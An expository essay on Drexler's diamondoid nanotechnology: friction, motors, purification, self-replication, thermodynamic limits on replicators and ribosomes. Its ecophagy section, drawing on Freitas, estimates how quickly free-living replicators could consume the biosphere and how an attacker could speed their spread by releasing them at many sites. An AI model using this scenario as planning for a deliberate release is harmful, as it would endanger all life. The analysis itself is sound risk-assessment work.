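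In their letter *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, which responded to a later article by Jones, Freitas and Merkle (2008) wrote that most nanodiamond crystals do not turn to graphite if something such as hydrogen caps their surface bonds. Supporters who commented on Jones's post also cited a 2006 calculation by Freitas, Merkle and others, which found that a tool could reliably place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond at room temperature. Jones welcomed the calculation but said it tested only one step of construction. He wanted to know whether finished and half-built gears were stable. The distinction is fair because a half-built part still has uncapped, reactive edges.

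A part doesn't have to be in its most stable arrangement if high energy barriers hold its atoms in place. Such barriers preserve diamond, which is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure. A hotter machine needs higher barriers. If every atom in the 3,557-atom gear had to cross a 2 eV barrier to move out of place, one would do so about every 3.5 billion years at 300 kelvin, but every 14 years at the 400 kelvin of Goddard's simulation. With 1.5 eV barriers, the first atom would cross in about four minutes at 400 kelvin.

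### Sticking and sliding

Microscopic machines etched from silicon often fail because their parts stick together. Jones, like Feynman before him, expected the sticking to get worse as parts shrink. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that etched surfaces are very rough at that scale, and that atomically precise surfaces would behave differently. There is a good physical reason to expect this. Attraction between a shaft and its sleeve would make them hard to pull apart, but it resists turning only if its strength varies with the angle, and the mismatched bumps on their surfaces keep that variation small.

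Cumings and Zettl (2000), in *Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearing Realized from Multiwall Carbon Nanotubes*, showed strong attraction and very low friction in the same object, a set of carbon tubes nested like the sections of a telescope. In the vacuum of an electron microscope, they pulled the inner tubes out, and the attraction between the walls drew the tubes back in. They placed upper limits on the friction, both at rest and in motion, and saw no wear at the atomic scale after repeated cycles.

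In 2004, Martin Dienwiebel and colleagues at Leiden University tested how mismatch affects friction by sliding a flake of graphite over a graphite surface at different angles. Friction was high when the two lattices lined up, which happened every 60 degrees, and more than ten times lower in between. A loose flake can rotate into alignment and lock, but a bearing with six bumps on one side and 14 on the other has no aligned position.

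These experiments support the principle behind Drexler's bearings but don't yet show that the bearings themselves would work. Nested nanotubes form by ordinary growth, and their walls have no dangling bonds to cap. Nobody has made a diamondoid bearing to a design, so nobody has measured the friction in one.

Mismatch also mainly reduces static friction, the force that must be overcome to start a part moving. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, a magazine debate with Drexler, Garfinkel (1990) quoted the MIT chemist Robert Silby, who complained that Drexler treated molecules as rigid machinery: "He bangs them and they go." Real molecules bend and vibrate. Drexler replied that bearings can have negligible static friction but always have some drag.

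Jones explained drag as a loss of energy to heat. If bonds were perfect springs, a solid's vibrations would pass through one another without exchanging energy. Real bonds stop behaving like perfect springs when they stretch far enough, so some of a part's orderly motion turns into random vibration, which is heat. He also said that where a direct comparison was possible, simulations of sliding diamond gave much more friction than *Nanosystems* did. In a later letter, Freitas and Merkle answered this specific criticism only in general terms, by citing experiments on mismatched surfaces.

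Drexler had already defended his treatment of friction in a letter to *Physics World*. He wrote that overlooking surface forces or thermal motion in this field would be like overlooking gravity or air in aeronautics, and listed the chapters of *Nanosystems* that analyse them. Jones, in *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, agreed that nobody who had read the book could think Drexler unaware of these problems. The book's numbers may still be wrong, and so may those from the simulations. Freitas cites work by Tuzun and colleagues arguing that such simulations can exaggerate how fast energy leaks between vibrations.

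Even a large error in the drag estimate would probably slow the machines rather than stop them. At low speeds, drag grows roughly in proportion to speed, so the power it wastes grows with the square of speed. If drag were ten times what Drexler calculated, running the machines at about a third of the speed would bring the heat back to the level he planned for. Michael Vassar, a supporter who replied to Jones's list, expected corrections of about this size and thought they would only delay the technology's effects.

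### A motor and its power supply

The small motor described in *Nanosystems* would convert electrical into mechanical power at more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre, a figure Rintamaki cites from the book. At that rate, a cubic centimetre of motors would handle a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The book's cooling system can remove only about 100,000 watts from the same volume, so a solid block of motors would overheat unless it wasted less than one part in 10,000 of the power as heat. Drexler's machines would therefore contain only scattered motors.

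The motor works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse. The generator uses a moving belt to carry charge and build up a voltage. In the motor, a voltage puts charge on the rim of a wheel, and electrical attraction and repulsion turn the wheel. The charge reaches the rim by tunnelling across a small gap, which is there because parts that touched might stick.

Jones called the idea ingenious but said that difficulties appear as soon as one tries to work out the details. The design depends on contact between materials that hold their electrons with different strengths. Drexler had not specified the materials, and metals, the obvious candidates, have surfaces that rearrange easily. Tunnelling also makes the motor sensitive to thermal motion, because a wobble of 0.02 nanometres can raise the current by half or cut it by a third. The motor might tolerate such fluctuations, but its designer has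 to demonstrate this. Jones asked for a design that specifies every atom, and for a test of that design.

Supporters mostly answered that a different motor would work. Vassar suggested replacing motors with diamond or nanotube rods that carry force into the machinery from outside. Another reader proposed a simple electrical lever that flips between two positions. Both ideas are sensible for an early machine, and Jones objected to only one motor design, but neither idea comes with a detailed design. Freitas and Merkle added that diamondoid motors, unlike those in cells, would not need thermal noise to work. In 2024 Rintamaki wrote that mechanosynthesised motors did not exist, and that the molecular motors chemists make by ordinary synthesis fell far short of the performance Drexler wanted.

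### Keeping the workspace clean

Stray molecules would react with the tools and the unfinished parts, so the factory has to work in a near-perfect vacuum. This is easier in a small workspace. At 10⁻¹¹ torr, about as good as the vacuum in which physicists place phosphorus in silicon, there is on average one gas molecule for every three million cubic micrometres. Most of the danger therefore comes from molecules that leak in, come off the walls or arrive with the raw materials.

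To supply raw materials, Drexler proposes the sorting rotor, a wheel set into the wall of the workspace. Pockets around its rim fit one kind of molecule. Each pocket picks up a molecule outside and carries it inside, where a rod pushes it out. One rotor would let in too many wrong molecules, so the molecules pass through several rotors in a row.

Freitas calculates how many rotors are needed to purify a supply of molecules. A cubic micrometre can hold about 10 billion small molecules, so he counts a supply as pure if fewer than one molecule in 10 billion is a contaminant. He assumes that each rotor improves the ratio of wanted to unwanted molecules about 10,000-fold. If only one molecule in a billion is initially the wanted kind, the ratio must improve 10¹⁹-fold, which takes five rotors. Other rotors could run in reverse to carry known impurities out.

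Purity on this scale matters because each assembler would need so many molecules. Building Drexler's 20-million-atom assembler from acetylene, which has two carbon atoms per molecule, would take about 10 million molecules. One of Jones's readers proposed a "6 sigma" standard for the filter, which engineers usually take to mean 3.4 failures per million. That would let in about 34 stray molecules per assembler, while at Freitas's standard only about one assembler in a thousand would receive any.

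Jones had asked for a valve that keeps out water and oxygen with 100 per cent efficiency. He later told another reader that he thought thermodynamics forbids perfect separation by osmosis, so his target was too strict. He made a better argument about the pumps in cell membranes, which supporters cite as proof that selective pumps are possible. Jones replied that those pumps work because they are flexible, and that they tolerate errors a dry factory could not. Cells therefore don't show that a rigid rotor could grip the right molecule, reject the rest and let go on the other side. Freitas's calculation assumes the 10,000-fold improvement, which an experiment would have to establish. The improvement also has to hold at every stage. It won't for a contaminant that fits the pocket nearly as well as the intended molecule, unless the later rotors have different pockets.

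A factory could make the job easier by starting with gas that ordinary industrial equipment has already purified. Medical devices would have to take molecules from blood, where Jones expected proteins to foul diamond-like surfaces as they foul most others. Freitas and Merkle answered that engineers can already change how strongly proteins stick to nanoparticles, and that the gears would be inside sealed housings. The housings would not protect the rotors, which have to touch the blood to take molecules from it.

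### What the National Research Council wanted measured

*A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council report for Congress, assessed whether molecular self-assembly could make materials and devices. The committee found that it could, up to moderate complexity. It also considered more ambitious manufacturing, which Congress had not asked about, and said that molecular machines would need very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency to make large objects in practice.

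The committee said that nobody could reliably predict such systems' error rates, speed, thermodynamic efficiency or range of chemical reactions, because experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It therefore had no confidence in predictions of how perfect or complex the products could be, and could not say which line of research would work best. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it.

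The report compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

The National Academies report recommended that researchers choose some basic experimental steps that the long-term goals depend on, outline proof-of-principle studies of key components that would be useful immediately, and find directions that biochemists were not already pursuing. It did not specify particular experiments, but it recommended funding people who could produce demonstrations linked to the abstract models. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, took this as encouragement, under the headline *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

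Jones wanted much the same thing. He accepted that nobody had proved Drexler's programme impossible, but quoted the physicist Laurence Eaves, who had heard supporters deny one "showstopper" after another and said he saw no "show-starters". Replying to a later article by Jones, Freitas and Merkle argued that diamondoid machinery had not had years of intense research, so the lack of results proved little. Jones thought the money was available but supporters had failed to persuade scientists to work on the idea.

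CBN's experiments are the kind of demonstration the committee asked for. They supply some data on two of its four quantities, the range of reactions and their error rates, but only for four reactions on silicon, and other laboratories still have to confirm the results.

There are no comparable data on speed or thermodynamic efficiency. A scanning probe is a large instrument that moves one tool under an operator's control, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast a molecular arm could work. Its energy use is even weaker evidence of efficiency, because the pumps and refrigeration use vastly more energy than the reaction does. To measure either quantity, someone would first have to build a molecular machine that carries out these reactions repeatedly, with its own bearings and power source.

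## Speed, self-copying, energy and heat

A single molecular machine would make too little in a day for anyone to see, even if every bond were perfect. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and one probe placing one atom a second would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ years to place them all. The desktop factory in *Nanosystems*, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes it, would make a kilogram in about an hour. Drexler assumed a million placements a second for each device, so this would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ devices. A device that could copy itself would reach that number in 54 doublings, which would take an hour and a half at 100 seconds per doubling.

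### Why small machines can work fast

Drexler argued that small machines can work faster because a short arm finishes its stroke sooner than a long one if both tips move at the same speed. Shrinking an arm to a tenth of its size in every dimension cuts its mass a thousandfold, but cuts the cross-section that bears the load only a hundredfold. The smaller arm can therefore take ten times the acceleration at the same stress, so it can reach the same speed in a tenth of the time and stop just as quickly.

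Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, reports that Drexler assumed a modest tip speed of 1 centimetre a second, about the pace of an ant, and movements of 10 nanometres, which gives a million movements a second. At that rate, an arm of 4 million atoms that placed one atom with every movement would take four seconds to place as many atoms as it contains. The 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms would weigh about a gram in total.

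A million placements a second leaves one microsecond for each cycle, including a change of tool. In a popular description by Drexler, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a spent tool slides down a tube inside the arm, a fresh one comes up and locks into place, and the arm leans over to the next site. The reaction also has to finish in time. If the tool presses against the workpiece for a tenth of a microsecond at room temperature, the usual formula for crossing an energy barrier gives a limit of about 0.27 eV on the barrier for the bond to fail less than once in 10¹⁵ tries. The hydrogen transfer that CBN calculated would meet this limit, because pressing the two sides together removes its barrier completely. A reaction whose barrier stayed above the limit would need a slower arm.

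Rintamaki wrote that Drexler's arm could place atoms only as fast as a scanning probe does. In a note printed beside the claim, a reader, Mark Friedenbach, objected that a scanning probe's speed is limited by the large crystals that move it, which a nanoscale arm would not have. Friedenbach is right about the mechanics, but his objection removes only one obstacle to a million operations a second. No experiment has yet come near that rate.

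Freitas considered even faster arms, moving at 100 centimetres a second, which might let a small replicator copy itself in about one second, but he called this "probably unachievable". If drag grows in proportion to speed, each movement would waste 100 times as much energy, and the arm would give off heat 10,000 times as fast. Hotter machines make more mistakes. Freitas cites Drexler's example of a force sensor 10 nanometres across, which misreads a force of 10 piconewtons 0.2 per cent of the time at 300 kelvin, 3 per cent at 500 kelvin and 16 per cent at 1,000 kelvin.

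### Joining small parts into large ones

Trillions of arms can't all fit around one object. Drexler's solution was convergent assembly, in which small machines make small parts and pass them to larger machines, which join them into larger parts. In his example, if robots assembled a car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots assembled each piece from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on, only ten levels would separate the car from molecules.

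Joining a thousand blocks into one makes something ten times as long as each block. For an object 20 centimetres across, the last machine would join a thousand blocks of 2 centimetres each. To finish in an hour, it could spend 3.6 seconds on each block, which is easy for an ordinary robot. The machines one stage earlier are a tenth of the size and can work ten times as fast, so a hundred of them could supply the last machine. Each has a thousandth of its volume, so together they would take up a tenth of its space. Each earlier stage likewise needs a tenth of the space of the next, so on this simple scaling all the earlier stages together take up about a ninth of the space of the last one.

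Drexler's design has ten stages, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Simple molecules in solution first pass through devices that sort and orient them. In the early stages, mills then build the molecules into blocks. A mill is a kind of conveyor that repeatedly brings the same tools to the same places, so it makes one product quickly but can't make any other. Once the blocks are about a micrometre across, programmable arms join them into the product ordered. The mills therefore do most of the chemistry, and the variety comes mainly from how the standard blocks are arranged. Arms that handle smaller pieces can make unusual blocks when a design needs them.

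Other designers thought this left a lot out. Merkle proposed a simpler layout with much the same performance. Phoenix complained that earlier proposals for combining small fabricators were too sketchy to show how hard they would be to build, and gave a more detailed one. Rintamaki intends to stay sceptical about the step from assemblers to large objects until he sees it happen.

The largest stages are the least doubtful, since factories already assemble centimetre-sized parts. Joining the micrometre blocks is harder. One face of a micrometre-wide diamond block has about 15 million surface atoms. If the blocks bond directly, those atoms have to line up with the atoms on the next block, and any stray molecule between them leaves a flaw. Blocks with interlocking shapes would avoid most of that chemistry but make a weaker product.

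### Machines that copy themselves

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. The idea seems paradoxical because a machine that builds from a complete description of itself has to contain that description, so the description would also have to describe itself, and so on for ever.

Von Neumann avoided this by using the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. His machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape describes; a copier, which duplicates the tape without interpreting it; and a controller, which runs the other two in turn. The tape describes all three devices but not itself. The constructor builds a new set of all three, then the copier duplicates the tape and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways.

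Von Neumann's physical version of a self-copying machine floats in a reservoir of ready-made parts. A free-living replicator would have to find, break down and purify its own raw materials, extract energy and carry its instructions with it. A machine that copies itself only inside a factory can leave most of this to external equipment.

Designers can choose how much of an assembler's power supply and control to place outside it. Freitas describes a "broadcast architecture", in which an assembler receives its power and instructions as sound, electrical or chemical signals. He compares this to a cell, whose nucleus sends RNA messages to millions of ribosomes. An assembler with two arms and no computer of its own could fit into a cube about 67 nanometres on a side.

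*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes exponential assembly, a scheme that leaves even more outside the machine. Two surfaces covered with loose parts face each other, and one of them carries a single working arm. That arm assembles a second arm on the opposite surface, the two build two more, and the number keeps doubling until the surfaces are full. The arms only assemble. Lithography supplies the parts and an outside computer directs every movement, so an arm separated from this system could not function.

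In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler defended Drexler's move from free-living replicators to factories. They were responding to a fear Drexler had raised in 1986, that runaway replicators ("grey goo") would turn living things into copies of themselves. They argued that a factory does not need to be able to move about, live off natural materials or evolve. Summarizing the paper in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler wrote that such systems are also simpler and more efficient.

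The engineering argument is convincing. Every function that lets a replicator survive outdoors adds parts, weight and time to each copy without benefiting the manufacturer. But this mainly rules out creating a free-living replicator by accident, and someone could still build one on purpose with the help of a factory. A stationary factory can also grow as fast as a swarm, as long as its owner keeps it supplied.

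### What has to work before the first doubling

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* says that Drexler's desktop factory, which weighs about a kilogram, could copy itself in about an hour, provided that it can make every one of its own parts. If a factory makes only 99 per cent of its own mass and its owner buys the rest, each kilogram of bought parts is enough for 100 kilograms of factory. But if the supplier delivers a fixed amount each week, the factory also grows by a fixed amount each week. Its growth is exponential only if the supply of bought parts grows exponentially too.

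A replicator that lacks one essential function can't double at all without outside help. A machine that relied on CBN's single-use carbon tools, for example, would stop when they ran out, however perfectly it placed the carbon. The full cycle also includes making arms, bearings and drives, assembling them, supplying them with molecules and instructions, and getting the finished copy to start. All of these steps have to work once before the first doubling, however fast the later ones are.

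Starting with more machines helps much less. A team that built the first thousand by hand would skip only ten of the 54 doublings.

Larger machines multiply more slowly because each copy takes longer to build and has more chances for error. Freitas estimated that a basic free-living assembler with two arms and a small computer would need at least 70 million atoms, which at a million placements a second means about 100 seconds per copy. Drexler's minimal assembler has only 20 million atoms. The table shows its growth at different error rates, assuming that each atom takes one step and a single error ruins a copy.

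| Error rate per step | Copies that work | Copying cycles per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | About 340 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 14% | 5.5 |
| 1 in 100 million | 82% | 1.2 |
| 1 in a billion | 98% | 1.01 |

Growth is practically impossible in the first row and only slow in the second. Beyond the third row, better accuracy hardly helps. This fits Drexler's own figure, reported in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that the minimal assembler could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. He expected mature systems to make far fewer errors, one in 10¹⁵ operations.

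With one error per 10 million atoms, a machine of 40 million atoms would double about 14 times more slowly than one of 20 million. This is because each attempt at a copy takes twice as long and fewer than 2 per cent of the copies work. A designer can avoid this by testing parts and replacing faulty ones before assembly, but the system must then also copy the testing equipment.

The machines also have to last. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that real replicators would wear out or be damaged after making some number of copies, and that their owners might switch them to other work. A population grows only if each machine makes more than one working copy before it fails. If 14 per cent of the copies work, each machine has to make more than seven attempts on average.

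A factory can grow faster than separate replicators because it can use new parts sooner. Freitas distinguishes replicators that wait until a copy is complete from systems that put each new component to work at once. If a machine takes 100 seconds to make its own mass and waits for a complete copy, its numbers grow about a thousandfold in 1,000 seconds. If every new part starts work immediately, the growth is about 22,000-fold. A factory can come closer to this second rate because a new arm can join an existing production line, whereas a free-living replicator is useless when half built.

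### Energy per atom

For each electronvolt that a process wastes per atom, it releases about 8 megajoules (MJ) of heat per kilogram of carbon. If all that heat stayed in the product, the product's temperature would rise by roughly 4,000 degrees.

According to Freitas, Drexler estimated that ordinary irreversible methods would waste about 100 MJ per kilogram of product if the designer made no special effort to save energy. That is about 12 eV per atom, somewhat more than it takes to break a triple bond between two carbon atoms. Drexler thought the figure could in theory fall to 0.1 MJ per kilogram if engineers developed processes in which nearly every step was reversible.

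The difference lies in what happens to the energy that a new bond releases. If the atoms snap together, the energy becomes vibration and then heat. If the arm holds them back as they pull towards each other, they do work on the arm, much as a descending lift can do work on its motor, and the machinery can use that work for the next step. This requires an arm that moves slowly enough for the atoms to keep up and a reaction in which the force changes smoothly. Nobody has measured how much energy a mechanosynthetic step could return, so there is no experimental basis yet for choosing between two estimates that are a thousandfold apart.

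A factory that makes a kilogram an hour and releases 100 MJ of heat per kilogram produces 28 kilowatts of waste heat, about the output of a household gas boiler. Cooling it with water that warms by 10 degrees would take a flow of about 40 litres a minute. At 0.1 MJ per kilogram, the waste heat would be 28 watts.

The raw material can supply some of the energy. In *Nanomedicine*, Freitas repeats an example of Drexler's in which a factory takes in hydrogen-rich organic molecules and oxygen. It keeps the carbon and in effect burns the hydrogen, which releases 17 MJ per kilogram of product. Even a perfect factory would have to give off 1.7 MJ of this as heat to offset the greater order of the product, or about 470 watts at a kilogram an hour. The other 15 MJ could in principle run the machinery, and an efficient factory could sell what was left over as electricity. A factory that wasted 100 MJ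 per kilogram would have to draw more than 80 MJ from outside.

The factory's computers would also release heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT × ln 2 of heat, which Freitas puts at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. If the computers erased one bit for each carbon atom placed, the minimum would be about 0.14 MJ per kilogram at room temperature, which is more than Drexler's lower figure for the chemistry. If they erased a thousand bits per atom, it would be about 140 MJ per kilogram, which is more than his higher figure.

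Designers can reduce the energy used for computing. Reversible logic computes without erasing its intermediate results, so it can go below Landauer's limit, but it runs more slowly. A factory can also do less computing. A mill repeats a fixed motion and needs few instructions, and one broadcast signal can drive a million arms that all make the same part. A free-living replicator that has to compute what to do with each molecule it meets can save much less, and Freitas expected computing to dominate the energy use of many nanorobots.

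Drexler's cooling system, at 100,000 watts per cubic centimetre, could easily carry 28 kilowatts out of a desktop factory, but the room around the factory would also need cooling. Phoenix expected his factory to use a lot of energy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes Phoenix's coolant as a fluid containing tiny capsules of ice and dissolved raw material. Ice works well because it absorbs heat as it melts without getting warmer. At 28 kilowatts, the factory would melt about 84 grams of ice a second.

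Faster self-copying produces more heat per second. If making each kilogram of machinery releases 100 MJ of heat, a kilogram that copies itself in an hour gives off 28 kilowatts, and one that copies itself in 100 seconds gives off a megawatt.

### Whether copying has a minimum cost in heat

In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012 preprint, published 2013), England tried to find the least heat that a self-replicator of any design must release. He started from the fact that molecular processes can run backwards. If a change releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, it is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its exact reverse. A process that readily goes forwards and practically never goes backwards must therefore have released a lot of heat or increased the disorder of the system itself.

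For a replicator, going forwards means that one copy becomes two, and going backwards means that a copy turns back into the raw materials it came from. The 2013 version of the result is

Δs ≥ ln(g / δ)

where Δs is the total entropy that one act of copying produces, in units of k, g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which each one reverts. Replicators that copy themselves faster, or last longer, have to produce more entropy.

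England applied the idea to the bacterium *E. coli*. He could not calculate the chance that a cell would turn back into food, but he argued that it must be smaller than the chance that all 1.6 billion links in its proteins would break within one 20-minute division. Each link lasts about 600 years in water. From these figures, and with a generous allowance for the order inside the new cell, he estimated the minimum heat at about 85 kT per link. *E. coli* actually gives off about 220 kT per link, so he concluded that it produces less than three times the physical minimum.

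He also compared two molecules that might copy themselves by the same reaction. RNA lasts about 4 years, and to double every hour it would have to release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, so it would have to release at least 16, which is more than the reaction can provide. If this reasoning held for machines, it would be a problem for diamond-like replicators, which are supposed to copy quickly and last a long time, because both properties would raise the minimum heat they must release.

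Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the reasoning doesn't hold. He objects mainly that the formula assumes fixed rates per replicator for both copying and reversion, a combination the laws of thermodynamics don't allow. For a population of n replicators, the minimum entropy per copy contains an extra term, ln n, so it would grow without limit as the population grew, which is impossible for a replicator of a given kind. If copying proceeds at a fixed rate per replicator, reversion has to speed up as the population grows.

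Replicators can decay at a fixed rate if they fall apart into something other than their raw materials, as most real ones do. But this decay is a separate process with no fixed relation to how they were made. RNA, for example, usually breaks down by reacting with water, which is not the reverse of the reaction that joins it. At high concentrations of one by-product, the reverse reaction can remove a unit of RNA in about a minute, compared with the roughly 4 years that England used.

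When Kolchinsky puts the observed death rate of *E. coli* into the formula, the minimum falls to 7.6 kT for a whole bacterium, less than the energy of one molecule of ATP. The real cell produces about 50 billion times as much, so the inequality holds but is too weak to be useful.

He does not dispute the underlying physics, and neither does *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), which derives England's basic relation again from different assumptions. The second law still sets a minimum for every replicator, which depends on the raw materials and the product but not on how fast the replicator grows or how durable it is.

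The table puts these figures on one scale. Those for the bacterium use England's estimate of its dry mass.

| Process | MJ per kilogram of product |
|---|---|
| Drexler's estimate for irreversible manufacturing | 100 |
| *E. coli* growing in rich broth | 5 |
| England's minimum for *E. coli* | 2 |
| One erased bit for each carbon atom | 0.14 |
| Drexler's estimate for nearly reversible manufacturing | 0.1 |
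| The same minimum with Kolchinsky's death rate | 0.0000000001 |

Copying itself is easier for the bacterium than for a diamond factory because the broth supplies ready-made amino acids. But the bacterium wastes only a twentieth of the energy in Drexler's higher figure, so that figure is not especially optimistic.

### Replicators outside the factory

A free-living replicator has to find its own energy and lose its heat to the surroundings. Freitas wrote his paper to find out how fast such machines could consume the living world, a process he called ecophagy.

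He first looked at fuel. Nanomachine designs of the time needed between 100,000 and a billion watts per cubic metre, while natural radioactivity in rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt, so replicators could not consume the planet's crust. Living matter is a much better target because it contains both carbon and chemical energy. On land it holds about 100 million joules per square metre, at least ten times what visible sunlight delivers in an eight-hour day.

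If heat set no limit, the population descended from one 70-million-atom replicator, growing at the fastest rate for a 100-second copying cycle, would turn the world's biomass into replicators and waste in a little over two hours. Wind at 10 metres a second would take about 30 days to carry the machines around the world from one place, but an attacker could cut that to six hours by releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites.

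Heat limits how fast self-copying machines could multiply. Freitas treated the Earth as a ball that radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, and asked how long the machines' last doubling would have to take to keep the average temperature below a chosen level.

| Average temperature of the Earth | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
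| 285 kelvin (4 degrees of warming in his model) | About 19 months | About 14 hours |
| 300 kelvin | About 4 months | About 3 hours |
| 373 kelvin (water boils) | About 12 days | About 17 minutes |

If replication takes 100 MJ per kilogram and the temperature limit is 300 kelvin, replicators that copy themselves in 100 seconds would reach the heat limit when they made up only 0.001 per cent of the world's biomass. After that, each doubling would have to take twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months in total. Faster replicators would only reach the limit sooner.

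Freitas took the slowest case, which he rounded to 20 months, as his main result, and argued that it would give people time to notice and respond. His own figures imply a shorter time. Burning all the world's biomass would release about 10²³ joules, but the times in his table assume about five times that much heat in the last doubling alone. Running replicators on sunlight would not add to the heat, because the model already counts all the sunlight that warms the Earth. If biomass supplies all the extra heat, the 19 months shrinks to about four, or to about two if half the biomass has already gone. That leaves much less time to respond, though even two months is hundreds of times longer than the two hours of unlimited growth.

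In the right-hand column, which matters more, chemistry is nearly reversible and heat would hardly slow the replicators down. Freitas thought this unlikely because no known design was so efficient, and because a machine that had to digest every kind of living tissue would need crude, wasteful chemistry. Both are reasonable guesses about early machines, but the laws of physics don't require either.

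Replicators powered by sunlight would not need to burn fuel, but they would soon run short of room. If building them took 100 MJ per kilogram, a layer one micrometre thick would need about a quarter of an hour to double in strong sunlight, even if it turned all the light into useful energy. Once a layer absorbs all the light, making it thicker does not speed its growth, and it could add at most about 100 grams per square metre in an eight-hour day. Exponential growth continues only at the edges, where there is still unshaded ground.

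### Scarce elements and impure supplies

Even with plenty of energy, a replicator can be slowed by a shortage of one of the elements it is made of. Freitas compared three detailed machine designs with the composition of the human body, which he used to represent living matter. Sulphur was the worst problem, because it makes up 4 to 8 per cent of the designs by weight but only 0.2 per cent of the body. A replicator might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself while it collected enough sulphur, which would turn a 100-second copying time into more than an hour. Copying could take up to 26 times as long because of fluorine, 19 times because of nitrogen and 13 times because of phosphorus. Similar shortages are common in nature. For example, a lack of iron limits the growth of plankton in the open ocean.

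A designer could avoid the rarer elements. Freitas thought this would be fairly easy for nitrogen, phosphorus and fluorine. He also considered "aerovores", airborne replicators made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which would live on air and sunlight. He estimated that an aerovore one micrometre across would copy itself in about three hours, and one a tenth of that size in about 17 minutes. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Hal Finney (2000) questioned whether anyone could build a replicator from those four elements alone, since most large designs included heavier atoms and many of the reactions in *Nanosystems* used other elements. Of the three designs that Freitas analysed, the fine-motion controller is 91 per cent those four elements by weight, but the gear and the pump are each less than 40 per cent, because more than half of each is silicon.

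Scarcity is a much smaller problem for a factory, whose owner can buy what it needs. The Nanofactory Collaboration expects its factory to run mainly on natural gas, propane or acetylene, with small amounts of other simple molecules, and lists 12 elements that would be enough to build most diamond-like machinery. Purity is the larger problem. An arm that places a million carbon atoms a second from acetylene uses 1.8 billion molecules an hour. If one molecule in a million is the wrong kind, the arm receives one every two seconds. At one in 10 billion, it receives one about every five and a half hours, but a factory with 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms would still take in about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ wrong molecules for each kilogram it made.

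Some impurities would do no harm, and the factory could throw away the parts that others spoiled. For a machine that copies itself, impurities count towards the total error rate. If Drexler's minimal assembler can tolerate one error in 100 million operations, and every wrong molecule ruins a copy, its supply has to be at least that pure, however accurate the arm is.

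## Ribosomes, DNA and designed proteins as builders

Living cells are the only machines known to copy themselves from simple raw materials. They do it in water, with soft parts and far more mistakes than Drexler's minimal assembler could tolerate. Drexler wanted to use molecules like those in cells to build the first stiff machines, and Yudkowsky treats cells as a lower bound on what a better engineer could achieve. The ribosome is the part of the cell that most resembles an assembler.

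### How a ribosome adds a link

A bacterial ribosome is a clump of RNA and protein about 20 nanometres across. Its instructions come on a strand of messenger RNA, written in four chemical letters. Each group of three letters, called a codon, stands for one amino acid or for "stop". Small molecules called transfer RNAs carry the amino acids to the ribosome, and each has three letters that pair with a codon for its amino acid.

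The carriers drift to the ribosome at random. According to *Deducing the Kinetics of Protein Synthesis In Vivo*, a carrier with the wrong letters leaves, one that nearly matches usually leaves but very occasionally gets through, and the right one usually stays but can also fall off. *D-stem mutation in an essential tRNA increases translation speed* divides a successful cycle into four steps: the carrier pairs with the codon, the carrier swings fully into place, the ribosome bonds the new amino acid to the chain, and the ribosome moves to the next codon. A fuel molecule breaks down between the first two steps, which gives a poor match a second chance to fall off, as in Hopfield's proofreading.

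In a fast-growing *E. coli* cell, a ribosome adds an amino acid in about a twentieth of a second, so an average protein of 325 amino acids takes about 16 seconds. Each link between amino acids takes the energy of four ATP molecules. According to *GTP before ATP*, the cell uses half of this energy to attach the amino acid to its carrier before it reaches the ribosome. Forming these links uses about 55 per cent of the ATP in *E. coli*.

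Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, estimate that a ribosome uses about 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 2 eV, to link each amino acid to the chain. That is roughly 1.7 MJ per kilogram of protein, much less than the 100 MJ that Drexler allowed for irreversible manufacturing. But the ribosome also forms fewer bonds, because most of a protein's bonds are already present in the amino acids it joins.

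Ribosomes make a lot of mistakes. In *Translation accuracy in E. coli*, Stikeleather, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that about 2 in 1,000 amino acids in the bacterium's proteins were wrong, while earlier estimates mostly ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. They cut up the proteins, weighed the fragments in a mass spectrometer and looked for weights that only a swapped amino acid would explain. They left out swaps that change a fragment's weight exactly as ordinary chemical damage does, so the true rate could be somewhat different.

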